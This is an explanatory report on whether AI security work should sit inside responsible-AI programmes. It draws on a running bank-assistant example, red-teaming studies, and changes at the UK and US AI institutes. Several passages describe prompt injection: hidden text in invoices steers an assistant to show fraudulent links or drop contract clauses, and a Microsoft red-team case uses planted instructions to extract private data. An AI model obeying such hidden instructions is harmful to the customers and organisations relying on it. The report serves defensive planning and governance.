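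*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* objects to one expensive method of protection, which is compatible with the view that a responsible bank must protect its assistant. The paper has a long section on what to do instead, so citing it as a reason to do nothing about attacks misreads it.

Protecting the system has limits, however. The link filter works because the bank can list every acceptable payment page, but the bank can't do the same for summaries of a contract. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant leave out a penalty clause, the summary will still be fluent and look harmless, and no simple rule will catch the omission. For that kind of task, the bank needs a model that resists the instruction or a person who reads the contract, and if it can provide neither, it should not offer the service.

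## What are the reasons for keeping security a separate discipline?

Security specialists have good reasons to want their own methods, staff and budget. Most of these are reasons to give the work to people who know how to do it. They don't show that a company can be responsible while ignoring attackers, and few people who give them believe it can.

### Four differences

Qi and colleagues compare AI safety and AI security by what each protects, what it protects against, how it frames problems, and how institutions govern it. They count biased, toxic and misleading output as safety problems, so their comparison covers much of what a responsible AI office does, although AI safety isn't quite the same as responsible AI. Most of the researchers worked at universities, and a few worked at JPMorgan, Sony, IBM and Nvidia, which sell or use AI.

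Safety work keeps a system from harming the world, while security work protects the system from people who want to exploit it. Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a debate about jailbreaks. Some critics say it hardly matters if a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, because the instructions are too naive to work. That may be right as a point about safety. A security specialist would answer that the safeguard still failed, and that people who learn to protect it now will be better prepared when models give more dangerous answers. A team that ranked problems only by the harm they do today would probably put off this security work.

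Safety specialists mostly worry about accidents, and security specialists about adversaries. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, show why the two problems need different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation. If noise has corrupted the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But the checksum is useless against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice has to calculate the number with a key that only she and Bob know. An engineer who had only dealt with noise could easily think the checksum was enough.

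Safety researchers also tend to work with average cases, while security researchers tend to work with worst cases. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. A well-informed attacker can remove a watermark from a text by rewording it, so a security specialist may consider the method broken. But the watermark still labels the output of everyone who doesn't bother to remove it. A team that used the same standard for safety and security would either discard a useful label or rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

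On governance, Qi and colleagues point to aviation, where safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and flight procedures, and security rules cover passenger screening and cockpit locks. The two sets of rules need different experts and resources. American research funders have made a similar distinction in AI. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded that research separately.

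These are strong reasons for having two kinds of expert, but much weaker reasons for leaving security out of responsible AI. An airline is responsible for both engine maintenance and cockpit security, even though they require different expertise.

### Specialist skills

Attacking and defending AI systems takes skills that fairness analysts usually lack, but ordinary security staff may lack them too. All 28 organisations surveyed in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. One security analyst was more worried about phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the standard software for building models already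 resisted manipulation. The survey predates ChatGPT, and security departments now take these attacks more seriously, but its findings are a reason not to assume that an existing department knows how to handle such attacks.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in published work on red teaming. In 69 papers about conventional cybersecurity red teams, no team had exploited an AI component. In 99 papers about AI red teams, every team had done so, but none reported scanning the rest of the system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software flaws. These papers suggest that each group tests the part it understands, though they are an imperfect guide to practice because many red teams never publish.

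Sinha and colleagues want the two groups to merge because attackers use whichever way in is easiest. Suppose the bank's link filter lets the assistant display any address on the bank's own website, and an old page on that site forwards visitors to any address included in the link. A fraudster could use the hidden text in an invoice to make the assistant show a link to that page, which would forward the customer to the fraudster's site. Someone who tested only the model might miss this because they trusted the filter, and someone who tested only the website might consider the forwarding page a minor flaw.

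According to Sinha and colleagues, opponents of this merger think AI is fundamentally different from other software and want separate channels for reporting its flaws. They fear that cybersecurity's existing rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. So people who call for "a separate discipline" may want to separate AI security from responsible AI, from the rest of cybersecurity, or from both.

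### Publishing results and keeping secrets

Responsible AI programmes value transparency, which can conflict with security. A lender that publishes its error rates for each group helps applicants challenge unfair treatment and gives little help to criminals. If the lender published the hidden text that had fooled its AI assistant, fraudsters could reuse the text.

Security specialists handle this problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the public is told only after the maker has fixed it. But many AI flaws have no known complete fix. Sinha and colleagues expect such flaws to need longer periods of secrecy and more coordination, especially in open models, since developers can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Lin and colleagues add that tools for explaining a model's decisions help developers find mistakes but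 can also show attackers what to target.

Qi and colleagues describe the same tension in nuclear policy. American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in American defences. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so negotiators had to specify which they meant.

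This is a good reason to restrict who sees the details of an attack, but not to keep all security results secret. Musser and colleagues describe a 2022 workshop on AI vulnerabilities where participants broadly supported telling people when someone uses a high-risk AI model on them. Many also wanted designers to disclose important trade-offs between security, performance and fairness, but many opposed publishing every vulnerability.

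The bank could follow that approach by publishing its attack success rate, the threat model, the number of attempts and the test date, while withholding the doctored invoices. Someone outside the security department should see the invoices. Otherwise the department could use secrecy to hide that it had barely tested the assistant.

### Independence from product teams

People who build a product usually want to launch it, so they are badly placed to look for reasons not to. According to Musser and colleagues, incentives encourage companies and researchers to fixate on small gains in summary performance scores. By default, many machine learning libraries also favour speed and slight performance gains over security. A tester who reports to someone other than the product manager will find it easier to say that the product isn't ready.

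But this argument applies equally to fairness. An analyst who finds that a loan model rejects too many good payers from one group also needs protection from pressure by a manager with a deadline. The argument supports separating security and fairness testers from the product team, and a single independent office could employ both.

Security can also be too separate from development. Musser and colleagues warn against "outsourcing" it to a separate team, because developers can't easily reverse some decisions after training a model. For example, many libraries shrink images in a way that attackers can exploit. Safer methods exist, but switching to one after training usually requires substantial retraining. A security team that first sees the model a week before launch can do little except report the problem. The bank could avoid this by having one security specialist help design the assistant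 and a different one attack it.

### Fears of dilution

Some security specialists fear that if security becomes part of responsible AI, people who understand only the principles will end up doing the security work. Ivezic argues in *Closing the Gap Between AI Principles and AI Reality* that consultancies have rushed to sell "responsible AI" services without the necessary technical depth. They can do this because the principles are easy to understand and ready-made frameworks are plentiful. A client that buys a governance policy may then think it has bought protection.

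Ivezic, who runs a consulting firm and advises clients on securing AI, competes with some of the companies the essay criticises. The essay doesn't show how often clients have come to harm this way. The worry is plausible, though, because a board can judge a statement of values much more easily than a defence against prompt injection. Ivezic is just as critical of firms that sell ordinary cybersecurity as AI security, and says that true responsible AI includes making systems secure, so the complaint is more about incompetence than about where security belongs.

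Including security in responsible AI could also weaken the field's other work. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation devoted to strong defences may neglect cheap measures that a determined attacker could get round, even though they reduce accidents. Fairness work could also easily lose money to security if they share a budget, because a hacked assistant can become a crisis within hours, while a loan model may reject people who would have repaid for years before anyone notices.

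Loose language makes both kinds of neglect more likely. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. If the bank's supplier made that mistake, it might promise protection against prompt injection after testing only what happens when users type forbidden requests. The bank would still not know how the assistant handles a doctored invoice.

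Some organisations avoid dilution by limiting their scope. The charter of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2024) covers risks including model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection, but excludes bias, hallucinations, misinformation and hateful content. Cisco's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the founding members, and Cisco is also a member. These companies sell AI, computing or security products and benefit when customers trust them. The narrow scope also spares them having to agree on what counts as bias or hateful content.

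Even so, the charter lists driving "responsible development" among the coalition's purposes, so its members appear to see security as part of responsibility and bias as a part for others to handle. That division works for a group that writes security guidance, because other groups can write the rest, but it works less well inside a bank. If hidden text in a document made the assistant insult a customer, CoSAI's scope would cover the injection but not the insult, and the bank would have to deal with both.

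### Medical devices and a word count

Qi and colleagues set out the differences between safety and security and conclude that risk management must explicitly include both. They worry that people who use the words differently will misunderstand each other. For example, researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume these would cover attacks, while officials used to treating safety and security separately might write rules that cover only accidents.

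The best evidence for keeping security separate comes from American medical devices. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks under federal quality rules, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed legislation in 2022 requiring them to do so. The general duty to manage risk did not reliably lead manufacturers to think about attacks, even though a wrong dose from a pump injures the patient whether or not a hacker caused it.

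Qi and colleagues also counted words in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 language models. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. This is weaker evidence, because developers can discuss attacks in other words, such as "adversarial" or "red teaming". The count also covers only one report, and leading developers now publish far more about attacks. But the count is consistent with Qi and colleagues' complaint that developers at the time seldom discussed vulnerability to attack systematically in their reports.

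Both examples support naming security explicitly, but neither shows that safety and security staff should merge. The medical device rules lacked a clear instruction to consider attackers. A manufacturer could follow such an instruction with one department or two, and Qi and colleagues offer no evidence that either arrangement worked better. A merged department could still overlook attackers if its instructions mentioned only safety.

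The examples also suggest that a company is wrong to leave security out of its definition of responsible AI on the assumption that somebody else will handle it. The bank would do better to add resistance to attacks to the checklist that every AI system must pass before launch, and to name a qualified person who must approve that item. That person could work in the security department.

### What security specialists can miss

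The report from the 2022 workshop is the best source on why security specialists shouldn't work alone. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) organised the workshop with a technology policy programme at Stanford. Employees of Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's DeepMind, which have a commercial interest in the subject, helped write the report, as did Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of an AI ethics consultancy.

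Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. Musser and colleagues explain that flaws in AI models usually come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method. Removing a flaw may mean retraining the whole model, and sometimes nobody can remove it. If a company has adapted the same model for many devices, a fix for one version may not work on another.

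Much of this is also true of bias. A lender can't fix a loan model that underrates younger applicants by deleting a line of code, because no single line causes the problem. Several workshop participants thought that AI vulnerabilities were in some important respects more like bias than like traditional software flaws. They recommended that researchers who study attacks consult those who study bias, who have long experience of how poor data and design choices lead to harm.

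Security specialists may still be the right people for the job. Sinha and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has its own unpatchable flaws, such as the Spectre weaknesses in modern processors and the insecure protocol that routes internet traffic. The industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds layers of protection. The workshop's participants likewise thought that existing cybersecurity processes could handle many AI vulnerabilities and saw no need for a separate set. But they warned companies not to give the work to existing security teams without extra training and resources.

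A harder problem is that people often can't agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make them harder for a facial recognition system to identify. The wearer may be a thief, may dislike surveillance, or may just be walking outside on a sunny day. Their report defines a vulnerability as something that allows a person to violate a security policy, so whoever writes the policy has to decide what people are allowed to do. If a security team treated all dark glasses as an attack and sent their wearers for extra checks, many blind people would face those checks every time. The team can't use its expertise in attacks to decide whether that is acceptable.

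Security tools can also discriminate. In *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin (2022) imagines a malware detector trained on data that includes the language setting of the computer each program was built on. The detector might learn to associate Chinese with malware and block legitimate programs and websites that Chinese speakers want to use.

The bank could make a similar mistake with invoices. Suppose its security department blocks every document that contains invisible characters, because fraudsters use them to hide instructions. Arabic and Hebrew documents can legitimately contain these characters to control the direction of the text. If the filter wrongly blocked one English invoice in 1,000 and one Arabic invoice in 12, the department might still report an excellent overall result, since most invoices are in English. A fairness analyst would routinely compare false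 positive rates across languages and find the problem.

Security specialists may also overlook harm to people outside the organisation. Sinha and colleagues note that traditional red teams mainly look for harm to the organisation itself, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. By that measure, an invoice fraud looks minor if only the customer loses money. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when a test covers social and psychological harms. They also recommend support for the testers, who may have to read disturbing material.

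### Separate experts with shared goals

Many writers who stress the differences recommend that specialists keep their own expertise and work towards common goals. Lin and colleagues, who insist on a sharp distinction between safety and security, still call for teams that include security experts, safety engineers, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want similarly mixed teams because they think current testing concentrates on flaws in models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact.

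OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a non-profit organisation of security practitioners, includes security in responsible AI, which it divides into four jobs. Two are to make the system perform well and treat groups impartially when nobody is attacking it. The others are to protect it from attack and to make sure that people use AI lawfully and ethically. OWASP considers the accuracy of a system that isn't under attack outside the scope of security. It advises security staff to master their own job before helping colleagues with the rest.

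These jobs still overlap. OWASP recommends giving an AI system as few powers as possible, which limits the damage whether an attacker manipulates the system or it makes a mistake. If the bank's assistant can't make payments, it can't pay a fraudster or accidentally pay the wrong supplier. The security department and the responsible AI office would both want that limit, and only one of them needs to build it.

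Galinkin, who then worked at the security company Rapid7, proposes closer cooperation, in which responsible AI borrows its working methods from security. Software companies rarely prove that a program is free of flaws, because a full proof can take more work than the program itself. Instead, they review the design, look for likely threats, attack the finished product and prepare for failures. Perfect fairness is also unattainable, partly because some fairness problems are too hard to compute and partly because people disagree about what fairness means. Galinkin therefore recommends a similar cycle of five steps, which the bank could apply to its assistant.

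1. **Planning and review.** The bank studies earlier failures and decides what it will do if it has to switch the assistant off.
2. **Design review.** Staff trace how documents enter the system, what the assistant can do with them and what the bank records.
3. **Harm modelling.** People from across the bank list the ways in which the assistant could harm customers by itself, and the ways in which one person could use it to harm another. The list would include both wrong answers for some groups of customers and doctored invoices.
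4. **Penetration testing.** Testers attack the whole assistant, including its filters, and look for bias as well as security flaws.
5. **Incident response.** When something goes wrong, the bank limits the damage, finds the cause, compensates people where it should and uses what it has learned in the next round of planning.

The third and fourth steps need both kinds of expert. Galinkin says the testing requires "both AI security skills and sociotechnical knowledge", meaning an understanding of how AI affects people and institutions. Security methods can also reveal unfairness. In 2021 Twitter offered rewards to outsiders who found bias in one of its algorithms, much as companies pay hackers to report security flaws. For larger risks, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends that developers of the most advanced models manage them at every stage, from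 planning to operation, as security teams do with software.

Someone who wants to keep security separate could object that Galinkin defines "penetration testing" so broadly that the term loses its meaning. The concern is fair, since a bank might run a bias audit, call it a penetration test and never attack the assistant. The bank could prevent this by requiring separate results for attacks and for bias from the same round of testing.

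Galinkin proposes an approach but doesn't test it, so there is no evidence that companies which follow it harm fewer people. Galinkin also assumes that an organisation can identify harms, wants to fix them and has staff with the right skills, but admits that most organisations lack those skills, and cites a finding that only three of 28 had assessed the security of their machine learning systems. A bank without those skills may have to hire outside testers, and it will still need someone on staff who can judge their work.

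## How have companies and governments divided the work?

Microsoft has one team that tests its AI products for both security flaws and bias. Other companies spread responsibility for AI governance across many departments. Britain has told its AI institute not to focus on bias, and the remit of its American counterpart doesn't mention fairness. There is some evidence that fairness work has declined, but much less evidence that security work caused the decline.

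### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for ordinary security vulnerabilities and for inputs that fool classifiers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that as Microsoft built language models into more products, the team increasingly tested for "responsible AI harms" as well, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and stereotyped images. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products.

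The team describes every problem in the same terms: the system, the person using it, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The person can be a criminal or a user who means no harm, so the same terms cover attacks and accidents. In one of the team's examples, which closely resembles the bank's invoice problem, a scammer's email makes an assistant show its user a malicious link.

To test for gender bias as an average user might encounter it, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. In another operation, the team found a security flaw unrelated to the AI model. A video application relied on an outdated component, so an attacker could upload a doctored file and perhaps reach the company's internal resources.

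Microsoft has merged only part of the work. Its Office of Responsible AI helps the red team define harmful content, other teams run standard safety benchmarks, and product teams fix what the red team finds. The bank could copy this arrangement without merging its security department and its responsible AI office.

### What the team learned

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons. They advise testers to start with the harm a system could do, given its abilities and use, then work back to the attacks that could cause it. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. They also found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, especially when testers combine several weaknesses. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions.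 They then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data.

Another lesson is that benchmarks can test only for harms that somebody has already defined, while red teams can look for new ones. A further lesson is that responsible AI harms are widespread but harder to measure than most security flaws. A tester can usually reproduce and explain an ordinary security flaw, but a model may give a biased answer only occasionally, for reasons nobody understands, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

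Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user receives it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. They say most AI safety research assumes an attacker. A security team that takes on responsible AI therefore has to learn to test what happens when nobody is attacking.

The team uses software to run more tests than people could by hand, but still relies on human judgement. An AI judge can recognise hate speech fairly well, for instance, but is less reliable on medicine. A single team can draw on many kinds of expertise. This one is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

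A single test sometimes covers both resistance to attacks and equal treatment. The red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, even though the later stages of training had used only English. This matters to a bank with Spanish-speaking customers, because an assistant that resists fraud only in English would protect those customers less well.

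The remaining lessons are that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, and that securing them never ends. The team aims to make attacks cost attackers more than they gain.

This is Microsoft's account of its own work, and it includes no data on how many flaws product teams fixed or whether users were harmed less. It is good evidence that one team can test for both kinds of problem, at least in a company that can afford many specialists. The figures end in October 2024, before AI agents became common.

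### Google's separate documents

Google has published its guidance on AI security separately from its responsible AI reports. Its Secure AI Framework, released in 2023, deals with threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection.

A company might write one guide for security engineers and another for the public while the same people test for both attacks and bias, so separate documents aren't proof of separate teams. A bank choosing a supplier would learn more by asking who runs each kind of test and who can delay a launch if the results are bad.

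### Who is in charge at other companies?

In their 2025 survey, Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked organisations which department had primary responsibility for AI governance. Information security, which in this survey includes fraud and privacy, was the most common answer, but only 21% gave it. Risk and compliance followed with 19%, and dedicated AI governance roles with 17%. Internal audit and ethics departments were in charge at 5% of organisations, and another 5% had nobody in charge.

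The survey also asked which AI risks organisations considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce.

| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Working to reduce it, 2024 | Working to reduce it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
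| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

Work on cybersecurity became more common and work on fairness less common, which fits the fear that fairness will be neglected. But information security was in charge of AI governance at 21% of organisations in both years, so the fall in fairness work can't be the result of more companies handing AI governance to their security departments.

Roughly half of the seven-point fall came from fewer organisations seeing fairness as relevant, assuming that only those that consider a risk relevant try to reduce it. The rest came from a drop in the share of concerned organisations that were acting on fairness, from about 85% in 2024 to about 73% in 2025. The survey doesn't show why either happened. Companies may have moved towards uses of AI, such as writing software, in which fairness seems less pressing.

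Security and fairness work may also compete for money, since 48% of respondents named resource or budget constraints as a main obstacle to responsible AI. A better test would compare fairness work at companies where security teams run AI governance with fairness work at other companies, but the published results don't include that comparison.

Researchers are publishing more on both security and fairness. At six leading AI conferences, the number of papers on security and safety rose by 23% between 2024 and 2025, to 641, while the number on fairness and bias rose by 13%, to 462. Fairness fell slightly as a share of responsible AI papers, from 32% to 30%.

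### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a broad remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* placed both safety and security within the institute's scope. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

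On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

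Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, because either the institute had never done much of the work on bias that he described, or the government was now ending it.

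Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit exclusion of bias. He said it was unclear whether the government still planned to address such harms elsewhere. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

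In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute*, Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the vulnerabilities of AI used in defence. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get systems approved before they were ready, and called for evaluation independent of industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it renamed the institute.

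Others objected that the institute was still too concerned with risk. Ayesha Bhatti, in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), argued for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the institute's name than about its work continuing. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying that safety and security "go hand in hand".

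### What happened to Britain's work on bias

The government said in response to Birtwistle that other teams would handle bias. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to the department's work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems are safe and responsible) and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant programme.

That programme was a modest replacement for Sunak's promise, and it ended in March 2025, a month after Kyle cited it. According to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a review by Kyle's former department, DSIT, the programme had provided just over £465,000 in funding, and all four projects it supported found some bias in the systems they examined. AISI reports more than £15 million in grant funding, over 30 times as much, though the two sums cover different periods and purposes, and the smaller one leaves out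 DSIT's other work on fairness.

The government had also broken up its main unit for responsible technology, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, three weeks before it renamed the institute. The unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its work would move into two other parts of the department. Murray (2025), a minister, later told Parliament in *Innovation* that work on responsible AI in the public sector had gone to the Government Digital Service, and work on AI assurance to a unit that promotes AI opportunities.

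The old unit employed about 33 full-time staff. When asked how many people now did equivalent work, Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, gave no number and said the unit's functions had no direct equivalent in the Government Digital Service. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether the work continued after the move.

*UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (Global Government Forum, May 2026) reported that the department had also redirected its work on data and AI ethics guidance. Ministers wanted to focus on replacing outdated computer systems. The existing guidance remained online, and public bodies were still required to adopt a standard for disclosing their use of algorithms.

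The AI Security Institute has fared better. The government abolished its parent department in 2026 (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026), but the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute had over a hundred technical experts and would take a significant role in shaping technical standards.

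### The American centre

The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new remit, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), includes guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre must also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The remit doesn't mention fairness or discrimination, whereas Britain's explicitly excludes them.

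In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST, the centre's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST could do this and still keep the framework's entry on fairness, so the instruction alone doesn't settle whether fairness will remain in the revised version.

Carvao (2025) argued that the centre's new name marked a shift from public accountability and reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive and believed that the institute's core mission would continue and had support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

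The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Limiting its remit to security and innovation has not made the centre stable, and a bank can't learn from its test results while they are unpublished.

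### Does security displace fairness?

The mandate of Britain's institute once covered both bias and security, but ministers later dropped bias and kept security. This partly supports the fear that security will crowd out fairness when the two share a budget or a mandate. However, the change was the ministers' choice, and there is no sign that security staff used up a shared budget.

Keeping fairness work separate didn't protect it in Britain either. The government broke up the responsible technology unit and let the grant programme end, though both were outside the institute. The American instruction on diversity language was also a political decision, and a separate fairness team at NIST could hardly have prevented it.

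At Microsoft, by contrast, a team that began with security came to spend more of its effort on responsible AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report whether fairness work elsewhere in the company shrank as a result.

A project in Britain's fairness programme shows what a strict division of work could miss. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news as positive or negative, for bias between richer and poorer regions of the world. They found no significant overall gap, but they did find that adding a strongly positive statement or some large numbers to a text could change its classification. DSIT notes that someone could use this weakness to mislead investors. In a company with separate teams for fairness and robustness, researchers who found such a weakness while looking for bias would need to know whom to tell.

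None of these sources compares how much harm people suffer under merged and separate teams. Staff numbers, budgets and remits are only indirect evidence, because a small team may prevent more harm than a large one that tests badly. A fair comparison would follow similar companies with different arrangements and count both the customers they treated unfairly and those they left open to attack. It would also adjust for how hard each company looks for harm, since those that look harder will probably record more of it.
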